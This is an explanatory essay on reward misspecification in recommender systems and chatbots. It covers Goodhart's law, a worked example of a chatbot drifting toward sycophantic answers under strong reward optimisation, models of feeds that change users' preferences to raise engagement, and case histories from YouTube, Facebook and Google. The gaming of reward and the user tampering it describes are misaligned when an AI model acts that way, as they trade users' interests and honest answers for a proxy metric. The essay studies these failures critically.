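# Reward misspecification on deployed platforms: how optimising business metrics can harm and change users

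## Metrics, rewards and user harm: the basic ideas

Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward engineers use to train or select a system and what its designers or users want from it. On deployed platforms, the reward is usually a business metric. A video site, social media feed or chatbot should be useful to people, but usefulness is hard to measure, so companies measure clicks, minutes watched, approving ratings or daily visits instead, and tune the product to increase them. Often this makes the product better. But these metrics can also rise because users are getting something worse that they click on more, or because long use has changed users in ways that make them click more.

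### How a platform agent works

Most large platforms rely on a recommender system, software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design, drawing on co-authors who work on such systems. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast filter then cuts the rest, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, typically by how likely the user is to react to it, and the highest-scoring items fill the feed.

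X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient case to inspect because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed the 2025 version backwards from the finished timeline. Each time a user opens the For You feed, the software gathers some 1,700 posts, predicts how the user will engage with each, filters out posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements. In documentation from May 2026, X (2026) lists fifteen reactions that its newer ranking model predicts, among them liking, replying, reposting, dwelling on a post and blocking its author. A weighted sum turns the predictions into one score:

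score = Σ wᵢ · P(reactionᵢ)

P is the predicted probability of a reaction and w is its weight, which is negative for reactions such as blocking. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. The weights that X published in August 2026 put a reply at 5.0. The probabilities are forecasts, but the weights, as Li and Gao point out, are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth, and perfect forecasts with bad weights still produce a bad feed. Outsiders can check only part of this scoring. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places on the live path where the code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out.

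The user then clicks, replies or scrolls on. The platform records the reaction and uses it to train the model that picks the next items. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, presents this as a loop from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behaviour. A chatbot can be part of the same loop. It replies to the conversation so far, and the company records a thumbs-up, another message or a return visit the next day. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models an algorithm that maximises engagement and notes that the same framework covers a language model that maximises human approval.

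Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a numerical reward, supplies the vocabulary for all this. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed. The reward is the number it receives after each action, for instance 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the standard way of adding rewards up over time, which, apart from a scaling factor, is the expected value of

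r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. At γ = 0 only the next click matters, and a policy that maximises it is called myopic. At γ = 0.9 a click ten items from now counts for about a third of a click now. γ can also represent the chance that the user stays for another item, so 0.9 describes someone who looks at ten items on average.

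Many feeds never use reinforcement learning, but the company's testing process optimises them in a similar way. Before a company launches a change, it usually runs an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares their metrics. Engineers keep the version with the better metrics, then repeat the process with the next change. This outer loop of selecting models, settings or designs by their measured results can increase a quantity that is not part of the model's own training. For example, a ranking model may only predict the next click, while the company keeps whichever model most improves retention, the rate at which users come back.

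### When the metric and the goal come apart

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that a company or a program optimises in place of a goal that is hard to measure. In the usual procedure, as described in *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a team chooses an outcome it cares about, turns it into a metric, and uses the metric to adjust what the system recommends. The metric may fail to capture part of the outcome. The most common proxy is engagement, meaning recorded use of a product such as clicks, watch time, replies or messages sent. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation is real but loose. Milli, Belli and Hardt observe in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) that people reply to a post because it made them angry, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. X's 2023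 ranking weights gave an angry reply the same weight, 13.5, as a grateful one.

Some signals are looser proxies for what users value than others. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently did not predict dwelling, meaning lingering on a post, although the 2026 model does. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the omission, arguing that optimising for involuntary reactions amplifies material people cannot help staring at.

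A loose correlation between a metric and an outcome can be good enough for describing users but fail once someone optimises the metric. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary economics, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers use it for control. The general form of this observation is now called Goodhart's law, and its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this later wording to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

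A related term, specification gaming, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a program playing a boat-racing game that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and never finished the race. They blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, and add that a weak algorithm may never find the loophole, so the specification has to improve as algorithms do.

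A simple formula shows why. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the reward into two parts:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the true worth of an output to the user (for Gans, the probability that a chatbot's answer is acceptable), and s is a spurious feature that earns reward without being tied to that worth. α, between 0 and 1, is how much of the reward tracks q. In a feed, s might be the pull of an alarming headline. In a chatbot, it might be flattery. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of truth or the user's interest. The spurious feature can also be length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that if informative answers tend to be long, a reward learned from human ratings may come to depend on length itself, and selecting answers by that reward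 then gives longer answers that are no better.

Gans works through a chatbot that can give three answers to a question, with α = 0.6:

| Answer | Share before tuning | Worth q | Spurious part s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before tuning, the average worth of an answer is 0.743. The reward looks like a decent guide at this stage, because A scores higher than B on both q and r, and C is rare. Tuning multiplies each answer's share by exp(r/λ) and rescales the shares to add up to one. The smaller λ is, the more strongly tuning favours answers with high r, and the further the chatbot moves from where it started.

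With these numbers, average worth first rises to about 0.86 at λ = 0.035, because A is displacing B. It then falls to 0.78 at λ = 0.01 and 0.55 at λ = 0.005, and as λ approaches 0 the chatbot gives only answer C, worth 0.4. A's advantage in real worth adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to its reward, while C's advantage in the spurious part adds 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Under gentle selection, C's lead of 0.02 matters little because C is rare, but under strong selection it determines which answer the chatbot gives.

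*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this rise and fall as characteristic of Goodhart's law, with optimisation of the proxy helping at first and doing damage past some threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same pattern to define reward hacking. In their definition, a proxy is a reward that correlates with the true goal under existing behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy serves the true goal less well than that behaviour did. In Gans's example, the threshold for reward hacking lies between λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.005. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the mechanism extremal, because optimisation pushes the system out of the range in which the correlation held.

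Optimising a metric does not always do damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat a metric as the goal plus an error and ask what happens to the goal as one selects for ever higher metric values. If goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the metric fades, a case they call benign. In the weak case the goal stalls below its maximum, and in the strong case it sinks to its minimum. In their example of the strong case, the error is occasionally enormous and is largest for the least worthwhile items. Clickbait plausibly fits this pattern, though they leave open the empirical question of how often real metrics have such errors.

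### A user who changes

So far we have assumed that the user doesn't change. Now suppose a feed serves a "broad" user who clicks a quality item with probability 0.5 and a sensational item with probability 0.4. Each sensational item shown has a 0.2 probability of permanently turning the user "narrow". A narrow user clicks sensational items with probability 0.8 and quality items with a lower probability. The reward is one point per click, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

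Always showing quality items leaves the user broad and earns 0.5 at every step:

0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5

A user who is already narrow and sees only sensational items is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. Let V be the value of always showing sensational items to a user who starts out broad. The first item earns 0.4. After it, the user is still broad with probability 0.8, which is worth V again, or has turned narrow with probability 0.2, which is worth 8:

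V = 0.4 + 0.9 × (0.8V + 0.2 × 8)

Collecting terms gives 0.28V = 1.84, so V is about 6.57. The sensational feed scores higher, even though the user initially prefers the other one.

Which feed is better depends on γ. Showing a sensational item to a broad user loses 0.1 of a click now but brings a 0.2 chance of gaining 0.3 of a click at every later step, which is worth 0.2 × 0.3γ/(1 − γ). The loss and the expected gain are equal at γ = 0.625. Below that value the quality feed is better, and a myopic policy would always choose it for this user. Above it the sensational feed is better. Even if only one sensational item in a hundred turned the user narrow, the sensational feed would still be better above γ ≈ 0.97, which corresponds to a person who looks at about 34 items. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally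 that, under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence the user.

Two different failures can now be told apart. One is misreading the user: the metric is wrong about what the person wants now. To get it alone, switch off the change in the example and let the broad user click sensational items with probability 0.6 while still thinking the quality items better. Every policy that maximises clicks, myopic or not, will show the sensational ones. Here r contains too much s, and a better measure, such as asking people, could help. (A measure that omits part of what users care about can still, in some settings, do arbitrarily great harm.)

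The other failure is changing the user. In the original numbers, clicks match preferences, since the broad user prefers quality items and clicks them more. Better measurement would not help. If sincere satisfaction ratings with the same averages replaced clicks, the sensational feed would still score 6.57 against 5. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a hypothetical navigation system, which could earn a high reward by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

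The failures can also occur together. With a click rate of 0.6 and the change switched back on, a myopic policy picks the sensational item to get the next click, and the user moves into the narrow state as a side effect. Researchers use "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that a system's outputs cause in its own future inputs. They use "user tampering" only for changing people as a means to higher long-term engagement.

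We cannot tell from the arithmetic alone whether the narrow user has been harmed. Carroll and colleagues use a similar example in which a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step of this influence at −100 and, once converted, rates each later step at +100, so any horizon longer than two steps favours conversion. The original Bob would never want the system to do this, although he would always want it to once converted. If the sensational items were string quartets, the same numbers would describe someone acquiring a taste for them, and the influence could look welcome. Calling a shift in preference a harm therefore requires a standard from outside the metric, such as what the person wanted beforehand or would endorse on reflection.

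Neither failure requires anyone to intend manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates incentives from intent, covertness and harm, and the two-state example has an incentive but no intent. Lerman likewise calls the mismatch on platforms "functional, not intended". The engineers don't even need to know that narrow users exist. Suppose they run an A/B test of the two feeds on broad users and count clicks. The quality feed wins over three items, with 1.5 clicks per user against 1.42, but the sensational feed wins over ten, with 6.2 against 5. After a ten-item test, a team that launches whichever feed wins will launch the sensational one.

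## From clicks to watch time and social interactions, 2010 to 2018

In early 2011 YouTube's recommendation team cared about video views above everything else. Views are easy to count, and so is the click-through rate, the share of people who click an item when they see it. But people click before they know what they will get, so a click on clickbait (a title or thumbnail that promises more than the item delivers) counts as much as a click on an honest title.

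Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* recounts the experience of Cristos Goodrow, who took over YouTube's search and recommendations in 2012. The team used a machine-learning system to maximise clicks. Views surged, but the team then noticed that users were often moving from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

In a later account of its recommender, YouTube gives the example of someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The viewer clicks a promising thumbnail and finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match, then clicks another and finds another fan talking. If only the fourth video has the footage, the recommender gets four clicks, while a better one that offered the right video first would get one.

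### YouTube's change to watch time

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) announced that time watched would become the leading signal for suggested videos, though clicks would still count. The company compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. Later that year YouTube began ranking search results by time watched as well.

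Ranking videos by watch time instead of clicks can put clickbait below plainly presented videos. Suppose 10% of viewers click a misleading thumbnail and leave after half a minute, while 5% click a plain one and stay for eight minutes. The misleading video gets twice as many clicks, but YouTube gains eight times as much viewing each time it shows the plain one (0.05 × 8 = 0.4 minutes, compared with 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 minutes).

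A few months after the announcement, YouTube gave its reasons, saying that more watching signalled happier viewers, creators would attract more engaged audiences, and partners would have more chances to earn money. The company also pointed out that the average household watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do". Treating watch time as a proxy for value to the user depends on the claim about happier viewers, for which YouTube offered no separate evidence.

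The target was the total time a viewer would spend on the next video and the ones after it in the same session, so later rewards now counted. This partly answers the objection that watch time favours long videos, since a short video that leads to more viewing also scores well. But a two-minute plumbing tutorial that solves the viewer's problem still scores poorly if the viewer then stops watching to make the repair.

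YouTube said that adding watch time to its recommendations led to "less clicking, more watching", with views falling by 20% and total viewing time rising immediately. Softpedia, a technology news site, however, reported that total time had fallen along with views, even though the average view had lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95. That 17% increase would not make up for a 20% fall in views, though the two figures may cover different periods. The longer trend is clearer, as YouTube told Business Insider that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change. This is good evidence that viewing grew, but very little evidence that people valued the extra hours.

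YouTube soon used watch time to guide other decisions too. It spent months testing how custom thumbnails affected watch time and engagement, then offered them to more of its partners in September 2012. Fortune (2019) reported that the company used such metrics in deciding how to pay staff.

YouTube eventually concluded that "not all watchtime is equal". The employee who wrote the company's later account admits to having stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube now surveys viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since many viewers never answer, a model predicts the ratings they would have given, and engineers check its predictions against real answers left out of its training. Arab News reported that the aim was to prevent the bad feeling that follows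 hours of uninspired viewing.

Star ratings are probably a better proxy than minutes watched, but YouTube concedes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore also uses human evaluators' judgements of quality, which can override the other signals. Surveys did not replace the older metrics. Search Engine Journal, reporting remarks by YouTube's Todd Beaupré in 2025, described clicks and watch time as still important alongside satisfaction. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube continues to put engagement ahead of well-being, but outsiders can't easily test this because YouTube has not published how much each signal counts.

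One of YouTube's own results suggests that the two goals conflict less than one might expect. In 2015 it noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and took steps to demote them. This increased watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving such videos alone. The earlier ranking had apparently given too little weight to long-term watch time.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

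Facebook also found that users often considered a post meaningful without wanting to like, comment on or share it (Wang and Zhuo, 2015, *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos*). It had therefore started to count time spent on a post, and was starting to count more of the actions users took on videos. But less than three years later, it gave comments and reshares much more weight.

In January 2018, Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). News Feed is the scrolling list of posts at the centre of Facebook. Its ranking would now predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. It would also favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses. The stated aim was to improve people's well-being. A month earlier, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) had argued that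 health and happiness depend heavily on the strength of a person's relationships. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

A second motive was the fear among staff that users might eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, drew on internal memos showing that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that people were writing fewer original posts. The two motives are compatible, and an employee in an internal training video expressed both, speaking of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

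The new metric was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the internal notes, gives the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that a reply to an invitation earned 5 or 30 points, depending on its type, but their figures otherwise agree. An interaction counted as "significant" if it contained at least five words or similar units of text. A share or message also counted if it contained a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two users were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points,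 the same as a thoughtful comment from that stranger.

The team settled on these weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than how, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The team also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the weights partly reflected what kept people posting, which is not the same as what readers found worthwhile.

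Facebook's later decisions about MSI depended heavily on usage. According to an internal research note from November 2019, quoted by Metz, MSI was "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, including daily users and revenue. In India, however, it was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook had given 11 countries a mix of MSI and more video. In early 2019 the ranking team decided that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". Many users had already told Facebook, in surveys in the summer of 2018, that their feeds had got worse.

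The change in time spent is less clear. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reported a fall that January, and Hagey and Horwitz found one in the internal memos, but the 2019 note recorded an increase in time spent looking at News Feed.

### How one weight reorders a feed

MSI points are based on reactions that have already happened, so the software has to predict those reactions to rank a new post. Facebook (2021) describes a weighted sum of predicted responses, like the one X uses. A lightweight model first picks about 500 posts from the 1,000 or more available to a user each day, and larger models then predict the responses to each one. A final pass varies the types of content so that the user doesn't see one video after another.

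Suppose a user could see a friend's photo of a puppy or an article attacking a politician. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are the MSI points of early 2018 without the closeness multiplier.

| Predicted response | Weight | Puppy photo | Political article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Love reaction | 5 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
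| **Score** | | **1.10** | **1.35** |

The article comes first. Setting the weight of an angry reaction to zero, without changing the other weights, the posts or the predictions about the user, lowers the article's score to 0.85. The photo's score stays at 1.10, so the photo now comes first. The order switches at a weight of 2.5.

Because a comment has a weight of 30, comments contribute more than half of the article's original score, although only one reader in 40 would write one. At that weight, the weighted sum loses an advantage that Facebook's engineers claim for it, which is that actions a person rarely takes play a minimal role in the ranking.

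Facebook's ranking score also included a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post could rise in one person's feed because of how strangers further along the chain would probably react.

The basic design is still in use. *Friend Bubbles* (2026), from Facebook's owner, Meta, describes adding a term for friends' interactions to the existing video-ranking formula in order to maximise overall video engagement.

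### What Facebook's own researchers found

Much of what outsiders know about MSI comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. They show that people inside the company began arguing about MSI within months of its launch.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was going viral while its content about self-care and animals struggled to spread. One post, about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti was not a neutral witness, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic. But a Facebook researcher found that November that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The researcher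 also looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

Other staff found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. A Washington Post investigation, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), reported that Facebook's data scientists found a similar pattern for emoji in 2019, with angry reactions much more frequent on low-quality news, toxic political posts and health misinformation.

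The Post's headline is slightly misleading about the weights. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that Facebook had given extra weight to all five new reactions, so "love" earned as much as "angry". The volumes support the objection. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would supply under 2% of the points from those three, but the damage came from where they were concentrated.

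Facebook reduced the weights in stages. Reactions went from five times a like to four in 2018, and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 the company set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. In the example above, cutting both reactions to 1.5 would have left the article ahead of the puppy photo, by 1.00 to 0.96, because the photo would also have lost points for "love". Facebook had to treat anger differently from affection. Staff had proposed this in 2019, but the company rejected the idea then because it was cautious about ranking emotions differently.

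After Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. This is the strongest evidence in the documents because it concerns the effect of changing a particular weight. It also suggests that Facebook had gained little from counting angry reactions.

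Facebook found downstream MSI harder to give up. In spring 2020 it removed downstream MSI for political and health content, after early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false material. An integrity team proposed going further. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook would therefore not accept a material loss of MSI even to reduce the metric's own side effects. An undated internal note, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a plan to test removing downstream share predictions for all content in countries at risk of violence, alongside limits on fast and deep reshares. The team planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as MSI and the number of sessions.

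Facebook could demote a suspect post by halving its score, which usually pushed it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, while a few reached a billion, and those stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

Facebook rejected the wider story that journalists drew from the documents. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations" and attributed "egregiously false motives" to Facebook's leaders and employees. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had counted before, and that Facebook had run three tests of it before launch. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before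 Facebook existed. Stone is right that a ranking formula did not create those divisions, but staff had claimed in their memos only that the formula rewarded people for exploiting them. Lars Backstrom, Facebook's vice president of engineering, came close to accepting this when he said, "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited".

### How creators and publishers adapt

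A ranking formula also affects what people produce. Within months of YouTube's change to watch time, some creators were making shorter videos, hoping that viewers would finish them, and others were making longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that their tactics might backfire and advised them to avoid "questionable optimization strategies". On Facebook, people posted comments such as "yes" or a single full stop to push posts up the feed. Until 2020, a comment like that counted as much as 15 likes.

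Publishers had stronger reasons to adapt. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell from the previous six months by 13% at BuzzFeed and 46% at the right-wing site Breitbart. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many publishers' pages.

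Political parties told Facebook the same thing. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that the social media team of one Polish party estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80%, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain said they had learnt that harsh attacks brought the most engagement. These explanations come from the parties, which have a motive to blame Facebook for their tone. Still, the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

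Ordinary users may adapt as well. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that good ranking makes people less careful about whom they accept as friends. If the feed hides dull acquaintances, accepting their friend requests doesn't make it worse, and people end up with an audience to whom they would rather not post anything personal. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

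This kind of adaptation is easy to miss in an A/B test. Facebook tried MSI on a subset of users before launch, but publishers write for their whole audience and have no reason to change their posts for a small test group. The test therefore compares two orderings of roughly the same posts, which start to change once the new ranking applies to everyone.

Suppose a party publishes ten posts a day, five of them negative, and the ranking gives each negative post twice the reach of a positive one. Readers see two negative posts for every positive one. If the party then makes eight of its ten posts negative, the same share the Polish party reached, readers see eight negative posts for every positive one. If the platform then removes the ranking advantage, the ratio falls only to four to one and stays there until the party changes what it writes.

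## Reinforcement learning for long-term engagement, 2015 to 2023

Users also adapt to a change, often too slowly for a short A/B test to detect. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People have to search again to find what they wanted, so the number of queries rises at first. Later, more of them abandon the search engine. A company that looked only at the first week or two would conclude that the change had improved the results.

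The industry's main argument for longer horizons is that they give companies a financial reason to serve people well. Clickbait gets clicks today, but people who keep finding nothing behind the headline eventually stop clicking or leave. If the reward includes next month's visits, those losses count against the clickbait. On this argument, the company doesn't need a theory of what people value, because dissatisfied users will show it by leaving.

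Some of the best evidence that more advertising gradually reduces use of a platform comes from Pandora, a music-streaming service. From June 2014 to April 2016 it randomly assigned 34 million listeners to hear different numbers of audio ads, an experiment that the writer Gwern summarises in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*. By the end, people who heard 5.0 ads an hour instead of the usual 3.6 were listening 2.8% less, and those who heard 2.7 were listening 1.7% more. About 41% of the lost listening came from people who had stopped using Pandora, another 41% from people who used it on fewer days, and 18% from shorter listening on the days they did use it. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, the effects of changing Pandora's ad load could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

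### Google's study of ad blindness

Google's search advertising group wanted to know whether people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call this "ads blindness" and its opposite "sightedness" in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

The slow effect of ad changes on users is hard to measure because the changes also affect clicks immediately. The immediate effect is usually larger, and it shifts with the season and with other updates to the system. Even a small shift can hide what users have learnt. The team tried to adjust for these shifts statistically, found it "basically impossible", and redesigned the experiment instead.

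In the new design, one group of users saw altered ads for about three months while another saw the normal ones. Google then showed both groups the same ads. Any difference in how often they clicked during this "post-period" had to come from what the first group had learnt earlier.

Getting a result this way took months, so Google added another group that saw the altered ads for only one day. It drew this group afresh each day from a large pool of people who otherwise saw normal ads. Each day the new group and the long-term group saw the same ads, but only the long-term group had been seeing them for weeks. Comparing the two showed how much users had learnt so far. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

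*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the conference paper on the study, reports that the main cause was quality, as people became more or less willing to click depending on how relevant earlier ads had been and how good the pages they led to were. In 2011, Google used such results to make the auction that decides which ads appear take account of an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported that both users and the business benefited.

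The study supports only part of the industry's case, though. Google split its revenue into six factors:

revenue = users × tasks per user × queries per task × ads per query × clicks per ad × cost per click

People who saw poor ads clicked fewer of them, but Google found no statistically significant learned effect on whether people left or how many tasks they brought to it. The researchers suspected that this was because Google already paid attention to quality, and noted that experiments on other sites had found effects on overall use. Pandora's experiment is therefore better evidence that people leave when a service treats them badly.

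Ads are also a favourable case for the argument, because people rarely come to want more of them. A longer horizon penalises whatever drives users away, but it also rewards whatever brings them back, including the sensational feed in the earlier two-state example, which was worth showing only because it changed the user.

### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

To optimise for long-term engagement, a recommender has to connect each recommendation with what the user does later. Engineers do this by modelling recommendation as a sequence of decisions. The state is what the system has recorded about the user, such as which videos they watched and for how long. The action is the next item or page of items, the reward is based on the user's response, and the horizon is how far ahead rewards count.

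Each recommendation also affects the next state. Someone who watches a first guitar lesson is more likely to want the second, so a policy can learn to recommend the first lesson partly for the viewing that follows.

The state usually changes after each item because the system has learnt more about the user and because the user may have changed. The algorithm only has to predict which actions lead to more reward, and it can do this without telling the two causes apart.

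### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube used reinforcement learning to recommend videos. The system was one of several that picked candidate videos for a separate ranking model. Its state was a list of numbers that a neural network updated as the user watched, and its action was a choice among millions of videos.

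The reward reflected several kinds of user activity, such as clicks and watch time, and was zero for any video the user didn't click. Chen and colleagues say they aimed to maximise "each user's long term satisfaction", but the system added up rewards over only 4 to 10 hours. If someone watches until three in the morning and regrets it the next day, the system rewards the viewing without subtracting anything for the regret.

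REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the policy π in the direction

R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here a is the recommended video, s is the user's state, and R is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. Moving the network's parameters along the gradient, ∇ log π, makes that recommendation more likely. The size of the step is proportional to R, so recommendations followed by more reward get a larger increase in probability.

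**Learning from logged data.** The algorithm assumes that the policy being trained also chose the recommendations in the data. This is easy to arrange in games, where researchers can generate millions of simulated trials at almost no cost, which Rawat (2026) calls "simulator omnipotence" in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. YouTube had no realistic simulator of its viewers, so it had to learn mostly from logs of what older recommenders had shown.

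Those logs are biased towards the items that older recommenders showed most. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old policy showed the worst item most often and the best item least often. Without a correction, the new policy chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. The ten-point and one-point items then each get 10/220, or 4.5%, of recommendations, because the old policy showed the one-point item ten times as often.

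**Correcting for the logging policy.** The remedy is to multiply each logged example by

π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where β is the probability that the older systems would have shown that video. If they would have shown it 1% of the time and the new policy would show it 5% of the time, the example counts five times. With this correction, the policy in the ten-item example learns to choose the best item every time.

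YouTube's team trained a second part of the network to estimate β from the logged choices because it could not look β up. The logs came from many recommenders, some of which the team did not control, and some always made the same choice in the same situation.

An exact correction would also account for every later recommendation by multiplying many such ratios together. The product can become enormous, so the team kept only the ratio for the current recommendation and accepted a small bias. (*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on this method by correcting over several steps.) The team also capped the ratio at e³, or about 20. Raising the cap to e⁵, or about 148, reduced watch time by 0.52%, perhaps because the policy learned too much from a few videos that had done well by luck.

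**Choosing a page of videos.** The basic algorithm learns to pick the single best video, but YouTube shows many at once. If the system draws K times from its policy, a video with probability π appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Training the policy on this quantity multiplies each update by

K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

YouTube used K = 16. For a video with π = 0.01, the multiplier is about 13.8, so training strongly raises the probability of a good video that the policy rarely picks. At π = 0.2, the video has a 97% chance of appearing and the multiplier is only about 0.56, so training largely stops raising its probability, which leaves room for other good videos. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that each video's value is independent of the others.

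The team tested these changes on live traffic, for several days each:

| Change | Watch time | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomised recommendations | +0.07% | not given |
| Correcting for the logging policy | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

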